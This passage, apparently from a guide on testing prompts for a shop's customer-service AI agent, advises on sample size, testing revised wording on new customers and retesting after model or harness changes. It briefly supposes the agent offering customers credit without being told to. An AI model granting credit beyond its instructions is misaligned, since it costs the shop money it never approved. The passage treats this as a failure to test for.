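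If the agent never offers credit in the 20 runs with step 3 deleted, it may do so only when told to, and the new sentence may be unnecessary. But 20 clean runs are too few to rely on, so the shop should run the full test on the shorter prompt. It should also test any revised prompt on new customers, because wording adjusted to fit one set of conversations can pass on that set and fail on the next. The shop should repeat the test when it changes the model or the harness, since either can change how well the agent follows the same text.
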